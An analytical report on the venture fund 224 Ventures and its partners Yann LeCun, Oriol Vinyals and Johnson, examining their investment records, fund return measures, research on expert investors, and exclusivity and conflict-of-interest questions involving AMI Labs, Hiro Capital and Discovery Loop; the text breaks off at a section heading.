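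Johnson invested through AIX. The Next Web credits him with investments in Perplexity and Wispr, a voice technology company. Everything Startups says he led AIX's deals in Perplexity, Chroma, which makes a database for AI applications, and Workhelix, which makes workforce management software. Some sources also credit him with investments in Windsurf, an AI coding tool, and Ideogram, an image generator, but the evidence for these is weaker.

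| Company | Partner | Round | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | LeCun, Vinyals | Seed, $3.1 million, September 2022 | Company press release |
| Perplexity | Johnson, through AIX | Probably the same seed round | The Next Web |
| Groq | LeCun | Not given | The Next Web |
| Wayve | LeCun | Series A, $19.8 million, August 2020; Series B, $200.6 million, January 2022 | PipeSeed |
| DatologyAI | LeCun | Seed, $11.7 million, February 2024 | PipeSeed |
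| SandboxAQ | LeCun | Series E, $300 million, December 2024 | PipeSeed |
| Workhelix | LeCun | Series A, $15 million, February 2025 | PipeSeed |
| Sooth Labs | LeCun | About $50 million, April 2026 | Bloomberg |
| Discovery Loop | LeCun | Seed, $1.2 billion, December 2026 | Dean |
| Wispr | Johnson, through AIX | Not given | The Next Web |
| Chroma, Workhelix | Johnson, through AIX | Not given | Everything Startups |

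The dollar amounts are the size of each whole round, not what the partner invested. Rows based only on a directory may be unreliable. PipeSeed leaves out Groq, and an NFX page gives LeCun 18 investments in one place and 17 in another, and wrongly lists him as a co-founder of Hotmail.

### The companies nobody mentions

PipeSeed's list also includes the real estate website Faira, the music app Antescofo, and Caption Health, which used AI to interpret ultrasound scans. LeCun backed all three at the seed stage between 2015 and 2019. The Next Web's launch story mentions only Perplexity and Groq. Launch stories normally leave out a partner's less notable investments, so readers see only the best two of at least a dozen.

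PipeSeed credits LeCun with one exit, meaning a sale or stock market listing. This was probably the sale of Caption Health to GE HealthCare in 2023, eight years after the company's seed round.

AIX's record has the same problem. *Meet Our AI Partners*, a newsletter from the investment firm Fifth Era, names eight AIX companies: Anthropic, Harvey, Hebbia, Hugging Face, Perplexity, Runway, Twelve Labs and Weights & Biases. Fifth Era has invested in AIX and sells access to it. It says that it did not choose the eight by performance and that they don't represent the whole portfolio. But at least six of them have been worth $1 billion or more, a proportion the rest of the portfolio is unlikely to match.

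The directory entry *AIX Ventures* says the firm has backed 36 companies across its two funds. It is a weak source, but if the number is about right, six unicorns would be 17% of the portfolio. On its face, that is a very good record, three times the 5.6% that Sierra Ventures reported for the most expensive quarter of seed companies.

The comparison makes AIX look better than it should, because it assumes AIX invested at seed. Hugging Face, Weights & Biases and Runway had all started by 2018, three years before AIX existed, and Anthropic's first round was $124 million, far larger than a seed round. That leaves Harvey and Perplexity, both founded in 2022. Two out of 36 is 5.6%, no better than the benchmark. This second figure probably understates AIX's record, because Fifth Era's list omits 28 companies and some of AIX's seed investments are still young. The fair figure is likely between the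 two, but calculating it would require a full list with the date and price of each investment.

### Price and stake in the Perplexity deal

Perplexity was worth $520 million in January 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and $20 billion after a September 2025 round, according to the investment firm MVP. An investor who bought shares at the first valuation had 38 times their money on paper by the second, before dilution.

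The seed investors did far better. If their $3.1 million bought 20% of Perplexity, a typical share for a seed round, the company was worth $15.5 million at the time. If later rounds halved their percentage, each dollar they invested had become about $645.

Nobody has disclosed how much LeCun or Vinyals invested. NFX lists LeCun's usual personal check as $25,000, which would have grown to about $16 million at these assumed prices. That would be a large gain for one person but would return only a fifth of an $81 million fund.

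224 would also have struggled to make this investment under its own rules. Its minimum check of $1 million would have been almost a third of the seed round, which at least nine other investors shared. A founder can easily make room for a famous scientist investing $25,000, because it takes very little equity, but a fund that wants a third of the round has to compete with the other investors for it. By January 2024, Perplexity was worth five times the firm's $100 million ceiling.

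Several of LeCun's other investments would have exceeded the ceiling too. Bloomberg reports that Sooth Labs' planned round would value it at about $335 million. Wayve's Series B and SandboxAQ's Series E each raised at least $200 million. Even if these companies turn out to be excellent investments, they are weak evidence of how LeCun will do with the small, cheap companies that 224 is supposed to back.

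### From paper gains to cash

Groq is the investment most likely to have earned one of the partners a large amount of cash, not just a gain on paper. The Next Web describes Nvidia's purchase as a $20 billion licensing and talent deal. In such a deal, the buyer pays to license the startup's technology and hires its key people, but doesn't buy its shares. Investors get their money only when the startup passes it on, through a dividend or by buying back their shares. Axios reported in December 2025 that Groq's shareholders would receive payouts based on the $20 billion price, with most of the money up front and the rest during 2026.

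LeCun's return depends on when he bought in, which The Next Web doesn't report. Groq announced him as a technical adviser in August 2024, when it raised money at a $2.8 billion valuation. If he invested then, he made at most seven times his money. Startups often pay advisers in shares, so he may not have bought all of his stake.

Investors in a startup can receive much less than the headline price of a deal. In July 2025, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its staff. Investors reportedly received about half of that money, and the rest went to the people Google hired. The coding company Cognition later bought what was left of Windsurf. If AIX did own Windsurf shares, its portion of the investors' half of Google's money would depend on the size of its stake and on its contract, since some classes of shares get paid before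 others.

Limited partners use two standard measures to separate cash from paper gains. Total value to paid-in capital (TVPI) counts both, and distributions to paid-in capital (DPI) counts only what the fund has actually paid out:

TVPI = (cash returned + current value of remaining holdings) ÷ money paid in

DPI = cash returned ÷ money paid in

If a hypothetical $50 million fund, the size of AIX's first, had put $250,000 into Perplexity's seed round at the price assumed above, its stake would be worth about $161 million at a $20 billion valuation. The example assumes that every other investment failed and that the limited partners have paid in all the money they committed. The table leaves out carried interest.

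| | Cash returned | Value of holdings | TVPI | DPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selling any shares | $0 | $161 million | 3.2 | 0 |
| After selling a quarter of the stake | $40 million | $121 million | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| If Perplexity's value then halves | $40 million | $60 million | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The fund in the first row is worth more than three times what its investors put in (TVPI), but it has paid nothing back to them (DPI). A high TVPI with a low DPI is normal for a fund only a few years old, and AIX's first fund dates from 2021, so a low DPI wouldn't reflect badly on Johnson. A limited partner would mainly want to know how much of the TVPI depends on one or two companies, and when someone last bought shares in them at the price used to value them.

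The Next Web, Everything Startups and Fifth Era give neither measure for Johnson's deals or for AIX's funds. If a public university or pension fund invested in AIX, its reports might include them. Johnson should be able to supply the figures for the deals he led, though fund managers who change firms sometimes need their old firm's permission to show its results. To be useful, his list should include every deal, including the failures, with the amount invested, the cash returned and the current value. Figures for the whole fund should be "net", meaning after fees and carried interest, because that is what limited partners receive.

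### Choosing a company or being invited into it

Perplexity's founders had connections to the investors Abbeel, Vinyals and LeCun. NEA (2023), the venture firm that led the Series A, describes the founders' backgrounds in its post on the deal. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive, earned his PhD at Berkeley, where Abbeel is a professor, and had done research at DeepMind, where Vinyals worked. Denis Yarats, the chief technology officer, earned his PhD at New York University and had been a researcher at Meta AI, both places where LeCun worked.

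NEA wrote that the founders' pedigree and speed had "attracted numerous industry leaders" as investors. NEA was praising a company it had just invested in, but the description is believable. A founder with this background can probably get a meeting with any AI researcher he likes, and well-known investors help him raise the next round. So Perplexity may have chosen LeCun and Vinyals rather than been discovered by them.

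An investor who is invited into a great company makes the same return as one who finds it. If former students and colleagues keep inviting LeCun and Vinyals into their startups, 224 and its limited partners will benefit. Sooth Labs fits this pattern, since its founders used to work at Meta.

Invitations to invest show that the partners have access to deals, which include poor companies as well as good ones. The companies an investor declines reveal their judgment, but angel investors rarely publish those decisions. Someone who wants to test the partners' judgment could ask each of them to name a company they turned down and explain why.

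Johnson's part in the deal is also uncertain. Everything Startups says he led AIX's investment in Perplexity, but Perplexity's own list of seed investors, quoted in Synthedia's *Perplexity AI Raises $25.6 Million, Launches iOS App*, identifies Abbeel with both Berkeley and AIX and doesn't mention Johnson. As one of AIX's investing partners, Abbeel could easily have brought in the deal while Johnson and the full-time team did the analysis, negotiated AIX's place in the round and looked after the investment afterwards. That work would still be valuable, and it is close to Johnson's current job, but the record would then depend partly on Abbeel, who is not at 224. Srinivas would know who did what, and a large prospective investor could reasonably ask to speak to him.

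### What 224 itself has bought

No startup appears to have named 224 as an investor between August and early December 2026, so the investments it had made by launch are still unidentified. This isn't a bad sign yet, because seed companies often announce a round months after it closes and may name only the lead investor.

Discovery Loop is the only new investment publicly linked to the partners, and 224 doesn't seem to have made it. Dean's post lists LeCun as an individual investor and names six firms in the round, none of which is 224.

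A founder with an offer from 224 can get better evidence than the partners' past investments by asking Johnson to introduce two or three founders the firm has backed. Those founders can say how long 224 took to decide and whether LeCun or Vinyals ever spoke to them.

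## Whether expert investors choose better startups

The partners' deals are too few to show whether people who build AI choose better startups than other investors. Economists have studied the broader question using records of thousands of venture investors. An expert might do better by understanding the technology, knowing the right founders, having a name that attracts founders, or helping a company after investing. The evidence for these advantages varies a lot, and some of it concerns things 224 doesn't do, such as leading rounds.

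Most of the studies count an investment as a success if the company went public or sold for a good price, because investors rarely disclose their returns on individual deals. This measure treats a company that returned five times its investors' money the same as one that returned 600 times, so a fund with a higher success rate doesn't necessarily have higher returns.

### Technical knowledge

Gompers, Kovner and Lerner (2009), in *Specialization and Success*, found a strong link between how much a venture firm's individual investors specialized by industry and how well the firm did. Generalists put too much money into the wrong industries and chose worse companies within each industry. Only the second mistake matters when comparing 224 with other AI funds, since they have all already chosen AI.

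The specialists in that study had previously invested mostly in one industry, so they may have learned about it by investing. LeCun's past deals mostly share a technology but range from web search to ultrasound scans. A researcher like him can tell whether a hospital software startup's model works, but may know little about how hospitals buy software. Since 224 mainly wants to invest in AI applications, this gap could often matter.

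It's also unclear whether specializing causes investors to do better. An investor who gets lucky in biotechnology will hear from more biotechnology founders and may specialize as a result. *Specialization and Competition in the Venture Capital Industry* (2015) notes that the earlier study did not model the decision to specialize.

Better evidence for 224's approach comes from founders who later became investors. *Transferable Skills?* (Gompers and Mukharlyamov, 2022) compared 825 investors who had founded a venture-backed startup with 12,195 who had not, using US deals from 1990 to mid-2019. Successful founders' investments succeeded 29.8% of the time, compared with 23.2% for investors who had never founded a venture-backed startup and 19.2% for founders whose startups had failed.

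The advantage was also much larger in the founder's own industry. Gompers and Mukharlyamov compared investors within the same firm and adjusted for signs of a good deal, such as the new founder's education and track record. They found that successful founders beat other investors by 5.9 percentage points in the industry they came from, but by only 1.6 points outside it.

This finding supports the idea that people who have done a job can judge others doing it, but running a company teaches hiring, selling and fundraising, which research mostly does not. The study defines success as a stock market listing or a sale, and LeCun's and Vinyals's current startups are too young to count as successes or failures by that definition.

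*Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) comes closer to testing whether scientists choose better startups. It uses archived websites and commercial databases to trace the careers of 16,425 US venture investors with at least one recorded deal. An advanced degree, such as a PhD or MD, made no significant difference to whether a given deal succeeded. But investors with advanced degrees had about 19% more successes over their careers. Investors who had worked at an established technology firm also had more successes over their careers.

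A career total depends partly on how many deals someone makes, so it is weaker evidence of judgment than the result for single deals. Neither category isolates AI researchers, because medical doctors also have advanced degrees and someone who worked at Google may have worked in sales.

Jackson and Strebulaev also examined 3,256 funds, and this result matters more to limited partners. Teams with certain backgrounds, such as experience at successful startups, backed more successful companies, but their limited partners did not earn measurably higher returns after fees. Either the data on fund returns is too poor to show the difference, or successful investors charge enough to keep the gains.

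The example fund in the first section, which tripled its investments and returned $2.12 on each dollar, shows how the second explanation could work. If better partners raised the multiple from 3 to 3.2 by choosing better companies, but took 30% of the profit instead of 20%, the limited partner would get $2.09 on each dollar, slightly less than before.

Similarly, specialist and generalist funds created between 1996 and 2015 earned much the same returns, according to a PitchBook analysis described by SSTI, an organisation that promotes technology-based economic development. Overall, there is moderately good evidence that experts choose better companies, but only weak evidence that a limited partner gains from this.

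### Knowing the right people

Venture capitalists find most of their deals through personal connections. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2016) surveyed 885 investors at 681 firms for *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* and found that only about one in ten of their deals came from outside their networks. These figures are self-reported, but investors have little reason to exaggerate their reliance on networks, since finding companies nobody else has heard of would sound more impressive.

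Better-connected firms also do better. *Whom You Know Matters* (Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Lu, 2005) used data from 1980 to 2003 to study the network that US venture firms form when they invest in the same companies. Firms with more influential positions in the network successfully exited a significantly larger share of their investments.

That result applies only partly to 224. The firm launched in 2026, so it has had little time to build up deals shared with other investors. It especially needs them because it doesn't lead rounds and depends on other investors to tell it about a round or make room for it. Johnson's contacts from AIX should help. LeCun and Vinyals mostly bring connections to researchers who might start companies.

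University ties are the nearest comparison. *Alumni Networks in Venture Capital Financing* (Garfinkel, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) finds that about a third of venture deals involve a founder and an investor who attended the same university. Investors were more likely to back founders from their own university and invested more in them, and these companies were more likely to go public. This is reassuring, because investors who merely favoured their friends would have backed worse companies.

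A professor knows far more about a former doctoral student than one graduate knows about another. The professor may have watched the student handle three years of failed experiments, while other investors have to guess from a résumé. This knowledge is probably the best argument for 224, because early investors care so much about the people. In a survey by Gompers and colleagues, respondents ranked the founding team as the most important factor in whether a deal worked out.

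*Attracting Early Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2017) reports a field experiment on the fundraising platform AngelList. The researchers emailed investors about real startups and randomly varied which facts appeared. Information about the founding team made investors noticeably more likely to click for more details. Information about the startup's early progress or its existing lead investors did not, on average. Clicking is far short of investing, but because the researchers assigned the information at random, differences between the startups can't explain the result.

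LeCun and Vinyals have a former supervisor's knowledge only of people they have worked with. When a stranger applies to 224, the partners will have to rely on the same résumé that other investors see.

### What a famous name is worth

Founders will accept a lower price from an investor with a good reputation. *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (Hsu, 2004) compared competing offers to the same startup in its first professional round, which rules out the possibility that reputable investors were bidding for better companies. Founders were three times as likely to accept an offer from a high-reputation investor, and those investors bought their shares at a discount of 10% to 14%.

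Knowledge at Wharton's article on the study describes a software company that received four investment offers of about $8 million each. It turned down one that valued the company at $20 million before the investment and accepted one at $12.5 million, from a fund with 33 earlier deals. The existing owners kept 61% of the company instead of 71%. For the smaller stake to be worth as much, the chosen fund had to make the company at least 17% more valuable than the higher bidder would have.

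224 can't get this discount because it pays the same price as the lead investor, which makes a famous partner fairly cheap for founders. A founder who accepts 224 gives up the other small investor who would have taken its place, so the relevant comparison is between 224 and that investor.

Hsu also measured reputation as an investor, whereas LeCun's reputation is mainly scientific and might do more to attract engineers than to reassure the next venture firm. In the AngelList experiment, the names of existing lead investors didn't interest the average investor, so a founder who wants LeCun's name mainly to fill the rest of the round may be disappointed.

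Fame also makes an investor's record harder to interpret. Suppose a famous investor and an unknown one are each offered the chance to invest in 100 startups. Twenty of the startups offered to the famous investor will succeed, compared with five of those offered to the unknown investor. Both investors have the same judgment, and each accepts 60% of the startups that will succeed and 20% of those that will fail. A third investor is as famous as the first but decides by tossing a coin.

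| Investor | Good companies among 100 offers | Investments made | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, with real judgment | 20 | 28 | 12 | 43% |
| Unknown, with the same judgment | 5 | 22 | 3 | 14% |
| Famous, tossing a coin | 20 | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The famous investor does three times as well as the unknown one, despite having no better judgment. Even the coin-tosser beats the unknown investor. These numbers are invented, but Jackson and Strebulaev used the Midas List, Forbes's annual ranking of 100 top venture investors, and found signs of the same effect among real investors.

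The researchers reconstructed the ranking from public data and compared investors who unexpectedly made the list with those who unexpectedly missed it. In the years after publication, the unexpected entrants were 5.5 percentage points more likely to make a new investment that later succeeded, about 10% above the average for the group. Better judgment doesn't explain the difference, because appearing in a magazine doesn't improve it. Extra help for startups is also an unlikely explanation, because the companies these investors already backed did no better than before. The most likely explanation is that better founders began approaching them.

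The reconstruction correctly identified only about 60% of the US investors on the list. Forbes also collects information directly from firms, so some "unexpected" entrants may have been better investors for reasons Forbes knew and the researchers did not. When Jackson and Strebulaev compared people just above and just below the cutoff, they found no significant effect on the overall success rate, though those just above it backed more companies that later reached $5 billion.

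Early luck could start the same process. Sampsa Samila, Ramana Nanda and Olav Sorenson studied 46,013 investments made between 1961 and 2008 and found no evidence that successful firms had a special talent for picking or mentoring companies. They concluded that early success led to later success (summarized in IESE, 2019). On this view, the Perplexity investment would help 224 even if LeCun and Vinyals were lucky to be invited into it, because it would make good founders more likely to approach the fund.

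This advantage is modest for most investors. In Jackson and Strebulaev's data, a deal was 1.8 percentage points more likely to succeed if the investor had one earlier success than if they had none, and 6.7 points more likely with five or more. LeCun has at least two successes, Perplexity and Groq, so he is somewhere in that range. Across the 17 companies that 224 could back at its target size, that would mean between 0.3 and 1.1 extra successes. An extra success could be valuable if the company becomes enormous, but the improvement is much less than a doubling of the success rate.

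### Choosing companies or helping them

A fund's access to strong companies is enough for its limited partners, but it doesn't help a founder, whose company was already that strong before the fund invested. Founders need to know whether the investor will make their company better.

Companies with more experienced investors go public more often, but partly because those investors get better companies, so a simple comparison exaggerates how much they help. In *How Smart Is Smart Money?*, Sørensen (2007) tried to separate the two effects by using the fact that each match depends on who else is in the market. A startup might get the most experienced investor in a quiet period, but a less experienced one when a stronger startup nearby is raising money. Because the rival changes the match without changing the startup, Sørensen could estimate how much the investor contributes.

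Experienced investors ended up with better companies, an effect called sorting, and also helped their companies succeed. Sorting was almost twice as important as the help. If an experienced investor's companies went public nine percentage points more often than a less experienced investor's, sorting would account for nearly six of those points and help for a little over three. Sorting isn't all skill, because it reflects the good offers investors receive as well as their good judgment.

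*The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) separated investors' help from their choice of companies by studying new airline routes that shortened the trip between a venture firm and a company it had already invested in. Because the firm had invested before the route opened, easier travel couldn't have influenced its choice. Companies became more innovative and more likely to go public or be acquired after the trip got shorter. The effect came mainly from routes that connected companies to their lead investors.

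Helping a startup can mean replacing its founder, who may not welcome it. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx studied changes to non-compete laws in 14 US states between 1995 and 2016. Non-compete agreements restrict employees from joining competitors, so the changes affected how many outside executives startups could hire. Companies that replaced a founder did worse on average, probably because struggling companies are more likely to do so. But when Ewens and Marx used the legal changes to account for this, they found that replacing a founder improved performance.

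Investors who had been successful founders may be especially good at helping startups. Gompers and Mukharlyamov estimated how likely each startup was to get a particular type of investor based on shared schooling, ethnicity and gender, which they assumed were unrelated to the startup's quality. With this method, successful founders still improved their companies' chances of success, while other investors with excellent recent records did not. This suggests that those other investors had done well mostly by getting better companies.

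That conclusion is shaky because the estimated benefit was about four times the simple difference in success rates, which makes it hard to say how much came from help. Jackson and Strebulaev report that a 2025 version of the paper found evidence of both selection and help but favoured selection. Researchers with detailed data on thousands of investors still haven't settled how much each contributes.

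In *Skill vs Luck in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues found that experienced venture firms improved the chances of founders who had no earlier success, but not of those who had one. A researcher starting a first company therefore seems to have more to gain from a good investor than a founder who has already succeeded.

### Part-time partners without a board seat

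Much of this help requires time or authority that LeCun and Vinyals won't have. Without a board seat, they can't vote to replace a chief executive, and someone running another company would find it difficult to visit often. The benefit in the airline study came mainly from lead investors, so a founder shouldn't expect the same from 224.

The research on investors' backgrounds has the same limitation. Gompers and Mukharlyamov counted only investors who served on a startup's board. Jackson and Strebulaev included other investors, but found that an investor's background was more closely related to a deal's success when the investor led a round or sat on the board. They also restricted their main sample to full-time investment professionals, which would exclude people in LeCun's and Vinyals's position.

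The benefits of access carry over to 224 much better. An investor doesn't need a board seat to hear from a former student or to be someone founders want in their round. The partners can also assess a company's technology in an afternoon, if they make the time. Most of what 224 gains from its scientists should therefore come before it invests.

Recruiting is the main way the partners might still help. In Gompers and Mukharlyamov's data, 30.3% of the companies backed by successful founders who became investors had a senior employee or board member who had previously worked with the investor, compared with 18.7% for unsuccessful founders. LeCun and Vinyals know many AI researchers, and an introduction takes one email. But their own startups may want to hire the same people, so a founder could ask them to name two engineers they would introduce.

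Johnson's background may matter more than theirs for running the fund day to day. *The Role of Top Management Team Human Capital in Venture Capital Markets* (Zarutskie, 2010) found that first-time venture funds had more successful exits when their teams had experience as venture investors and startup executives. Johnson has both kinds of experience.

### When expertise gets in the way

IMD, a Swiss business school, argues for generalist investors because founders often supply the specialist knowledge themselves and benefit more from someone who has seen a similar product succeed in another industry. A researcher who can already train models and is founding a first company could benefit more from advice on pricing or a first sales hire than from a second opinion on the architecture. Johnson's product experience might cover some of this.

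Experts could also invest too eagerly when their own field is booming. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues found in separate work that venture firms with the most experience in an industry increased their investments most in response to stock market signals of opportunities there, but their success rate did not fall significantly. That is somewhat reassuring for a fund investing in AI in 2026, although a success rate doesn't account for the prices the firms paid.

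A more serious risk is that scientists become attached to their own approach. LeCun has argued for years that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, will not reach human-level intelligence. He thinks they don't understand the physical world well enough and can't plan properly. He favours world models, which learn to predict what will happen next in an environment, including the effects of the system's own actions. AMI Labs is building them, so he could lose money and reputation if this view is wrong.

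One of his arguments is a simple calculation. Suppose each word a model produces has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, independently of the other words. The chance that an answer of *n* words stays correct is then:

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per word, a 500-word answer would have a 0.7% chance of being right. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that errors accumulate this way is doubtful, because a model can notice a mistake and fix it, or run a program to check its work. Language models now complete long programming tasks that would be almost impossible if errors did accumulate this way.

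LeCun could invest well or badly whether or not he is right to doubt that language models will reach human-level intelligence. Those doubts shouldn't stop him from backing most AI applications, because a company can make a lot of money from a technology that never reaches that level. He invested in Perplexity, for example, which depends on language models.

They matter more when a startup's prospects depend on how fast language models improve. Someone who expects progress to slow would turn down a company whose product works only half the time today but would work well with a much better model. The same person might back a company that sells a fix for a weakness in current models, then lose the investment when the next model no longer has that weakness. If LeCun underestimates language models, he will tend to make both mistakes, and missing a huge winner would cost far more than the failed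 investment.

Vinyals, who has spent years building Gemini, might correct for this. He could have the opposite bias, towards the methods that worked at Google, but the fund is safer if its two experts disagree than if they share a blind spot. His disagreement would help less if 224's votes must be unanimous, because LeCun's doubts alone could then block an investment.

A founder whose company relies on rapid progress in language models should raise the subject with LeCun before the vote. Useful questions include what result would change his mind and whether he has ever backed a company whose technical approach he thought was wrong. A limited partner could ask Johnson to describe a deal on which the two scientists disagreed and how the firm decided.

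## Exclusive commitments and conflicts of interest

The managers of LeCun's first venture fund said it collapsed because he already had exclusive arrangements with other funds. On 10 July 2026, a new firm called Extelligence Invest named him as a "non-managing" general partner, a title that suggests a share in the firm without running it. The firm scrapped the fund about eight hours later.

The Next Web's *Yann LeCun’s new VC fund lasted eight hours. Then it vanished* reports that Sifted, which covers European startups, broke the news after checking LeCun's involvement with his spokesperson. About six hours later, Extelligence told Sifted it had "recently learned" of LeCun's "existing exclusive relationships with other funds" and cited legal and contractual complications. His spokesperson then said he had withdrawn and called the firm one of his many projects. Roughly ten minutes later, Extelligence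 said it would not launch the fund. Its website went down, then came back on Saturday without any names.

Extelligence had planned to back early-stage startups in Asia, Europe and North America, in areas from longevity to computing. The other non-managing general partner was Tony Chan, a mathematician and former university president. The website listed 29 companies as backed by the firm, but a source told Sifted that these were the partners' own angel investments, included to show a track record.

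The firm's regulatory claims were also doubtful. A copy of the Extelligence Invest website describes the firm as "fully registered" with the SEC as an exempt reporting adviser, but exempt reporting advisers file reports instead of registering. Chris O'Brien, who writes the French Tech Journal, looked for the filing and found no record of it.

LeCun called the episode a miscommunication, which is compatible with Extelligence's account, but neither he nor the firm has named the other funds. No source links the exclusive relationships to 224 Ventures. The Next Web wrote in August that 224 "appears to have resolved whatever the conflict was", but this is the reporter's inference. 224 already existed in July, since one of its SPVs filed a Form D two days before Extelligence's launch, but no public evidence shows whether LeCun had agreed to join by then.

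Extelligence doesn't seem to have used LeCun's name without his knowledge, because his spokesperson confirmed the role in advance. More likely, nobody compared the new agreement with his old ones before the announcement. A limited partner in 224 should ask Johnson whether the firm's lawyers have read every contract that restricts where LeCun and Vinyals can invest. The fund's documents could also include a statement that none of those contracts conflicts with either man's work at 224, which would give investors a legal claim if it proved false.

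### What "exclusively" covers

All three partners will invest only through 224, according to The Next Web's August story. Everything Startups repeats this, probably from the same announcement. Neither quotes the contract.

Limited partners want this kind of promise because a partner could otherwise put personal money into the best startups and leave the rest to the fund. LeCun's share of 224's profits already reduces that temptation. If a startup returned 50 times what its investors paid, he would earn about $1.2 million on a personal check of $25,000, his usual amount according to NFX. If 224 invested $1 million instead, the profit would be $49 million. Carried interest at the usual 20% would be $9.8 million, and LeCun's third would be about $3.3 million, provided the fund had already repaid its limited partners.

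He would therefore earn more by bringing the company to 224, and would risk little of his own money. The promise matters most when a startup has room for a $25,000 investment but not a $1 million one, as may have been true of Perplexity's seed round.

LeCun's investment in Discovery Loop raises the question of what the promise allows. Dean announced the $1.2 billion round on 2 December 2026, four months after 224's launch. His description of LeCun as an "individual investor" suggests that LeCun invested personally, not through 224. But Dean doesn't identify the legal vehicle, and people often invest through a family trust or an SPV that pools many small checks.

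Such an investment seems to contradict the promise, but exclusivity clauses usually have exceptions.

| Common exception | Would it cover LeCun's investment in Discovery Loop? |
|---|---|
| Shares a partner owned before joining, and later investments in the same company | Only if he had committed by the time he joined, and Discovery Loop was founded that same month |
| A company the partner founded | No, though it would cover Vinyals's shares |
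| Publicly traded shares and stakes in other funds | Not if he invested directly |
| Companies outside the fund's strategy | Probably, since 224 invests only below $100 million |
| Deals the fund has declined or its advisory committee has approved | Yes, if either happened |
| Personal checks below an agreed size | Possibly, since the amount is undisclosed |

The exception for companies outside the fund's strategy is the most likely explanation. It would also have been awkward for 224 to invest in a company that one of its partners had just founded, so a personal investment by LeCun may have been the better choice. Still, if the promise covers only deals that 224 could make itself, it is narrower than the launch coverage suggests. A limited partner can ask Johnson for the clause and the date of any approval of this investment.

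### LeCun's role at Hiro Capital

LeCun also advises Hiro Capital, a venture firm with offices in London and Luxembourg. Hiro Capital (2025) announced in December 2025 that he had joined the advisory board of its third fund. The fund puts €5 million to €50 million into each investment, in fields including robotics and "spatial AI" (AI that works with physical space). He still held the role in mid-July, according to Sifted's *Yann LeCun launched a new VC fund — then quit. What happened?* (2026).

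Advising a fund is different from investing through it, so LeCun could keep both roles without breaking the promise as reported. The two funds' target deals also rarely overlap, because Hiro's smallest check is about as large as 224's biggest and Hiro concentrates on Europe, which 224 doesn't list among its regions. An agreement to divide the regions would explain why 224 leaves out Europe, but neither firm has announced one.

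A conflict is more likely when a company backed by 224 grows large enough for Hiro to invest in. If Hiro invested at a high price, 224's stake would rise in value on paper, which would help 224 raise its next fund. LeCun would then have a reason to recommend the company to Hiro even if the price was too high. The usual remedy is for him to disclose his interest to both firms and stay out of the discussion. That works poorly if Hiro looked at the company mainly because LeCun was involved. A limited partner should ask whether Hiro pays him and whether he gets a share of its profits, as advisers sometimes do.

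Hiro has already invested in one of LeCun's companies. In Tech.eu's *Hiro Capital boss on LeCun, Clegg, and AI investing* (2026), Luke Alvarez, Hiro's managing partner, says the relationship gave the firm "an early heads up" about AMI Labs. Hiro put about €50 million into AMI, the top of its range and the first investment from a fund it was still raising. The fund's target was more than €500 million, so up to a tenth of the money could depend on its adviser's company.

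The price Hiro paid to invest in AMI was probably fair to Hiro's own investors, though the deal could look like a favour to LeCun. Four other investors led the round alongside Hiro, and AMI had enough demand to choose its investors, so if anything, AMI did Hiro a favour by letting it invest.

Alvarez also said that Hiro would probably not invest in another world-model company. He didn't attribute this to LeCun, and a fund may reasonably want only one such investment. But a founder competing with AMI has little reason to pitch Hiro and should find out early whether 224 has a similar policy.

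### AMI Labs and Discovery Loop

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The new investors therefore own about 23% of a company worth $4.53 billion. Hiro's €50 million was nearly 6% of the round and bought about 1.3% of AMI.

LeCun had sought around €500 million but raised €890 million, The Next Web (2026) reported. Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota are among the backers. AMI is based in Paris, with offices planned in New York, Montreal and Singapore. Its intended uses for world models include robots, industrial control and wearable devices, according to the trade publication VKTR.

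Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the seed round of Discovery Loop, which aims to automate work in machine learning, engineering and science. It has not disclosed a valuation, and *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* describes its commercial plans as undefined. Dean writes that the company has 43 people and has shown early results to a small group of companies. It has also built much of its own software, including a system for scheduling computing jobs and a coding tool for AI agents.

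Both companies have ties to their founders' former employers. Alphabet, which owns Google, invested in Discovery Loop. Meta and AMI planned a partnership, though Meta did not invest, according to Fortune (2025). A founder competing with Google or Meta may want to know how close these relationships are.

224's interests overlap heavily with the work of AMI and Discovery Loop. A robotics startup could compete with AMI, an infrastructure startup could compete with Discovery Loop, and a startup training new kinds of models could compete with either. Ordinary applications, such as software for accountants, carry little risk of conflict. Discovery Loop is the harder case because it hasn't decided what to sell, so a founder can't tell whether it will become a competitor.

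### When a competitor pitches 224

Suppose a startup has trained a small model to control warehouse robots and asks 224 for $2.5 million. AMI is working on the same problem.

Since all three partners reportedly assess every deal, LeCun would normally see the pitch. He could learn which training data worked, which customers might pay and which experiments failed. The failed experiments may be the most useful to AMI, because knowing about them would save it months of work. Even if he did nothing dishonest, he would still remember what he had read when AMI was choosing between two research directions six months later.

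The Next Web reports that LeCun sees 224 partly as a way to keep up with new AI developments. Keeping up makes him a better investor, but he is also AMI's executive chairman, and he would be learning about those developments from companies that might compete with AMI.

The usual remedy is an information barrier, a rule that keeps documents and conversations away from the person with the conflict. A large bank can put its teams on separate floors, but at 224 the barrier would mostly consist of Johnson reading each pitch first and not forwarding some of them. This works only if he recognises from the first email that the company is a competitor and never mentions it to LeCun afterwards.

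A confidentiality agreement would help, but most venture investors refuse to sign one before hearing a pitch because they see so many similar ideas. Founders can protect themselves better by showing results without explaining the method. Before sending anything more, the founder should ask Johnson who will read it and whether he will keep it from LeCun.

### Who votes

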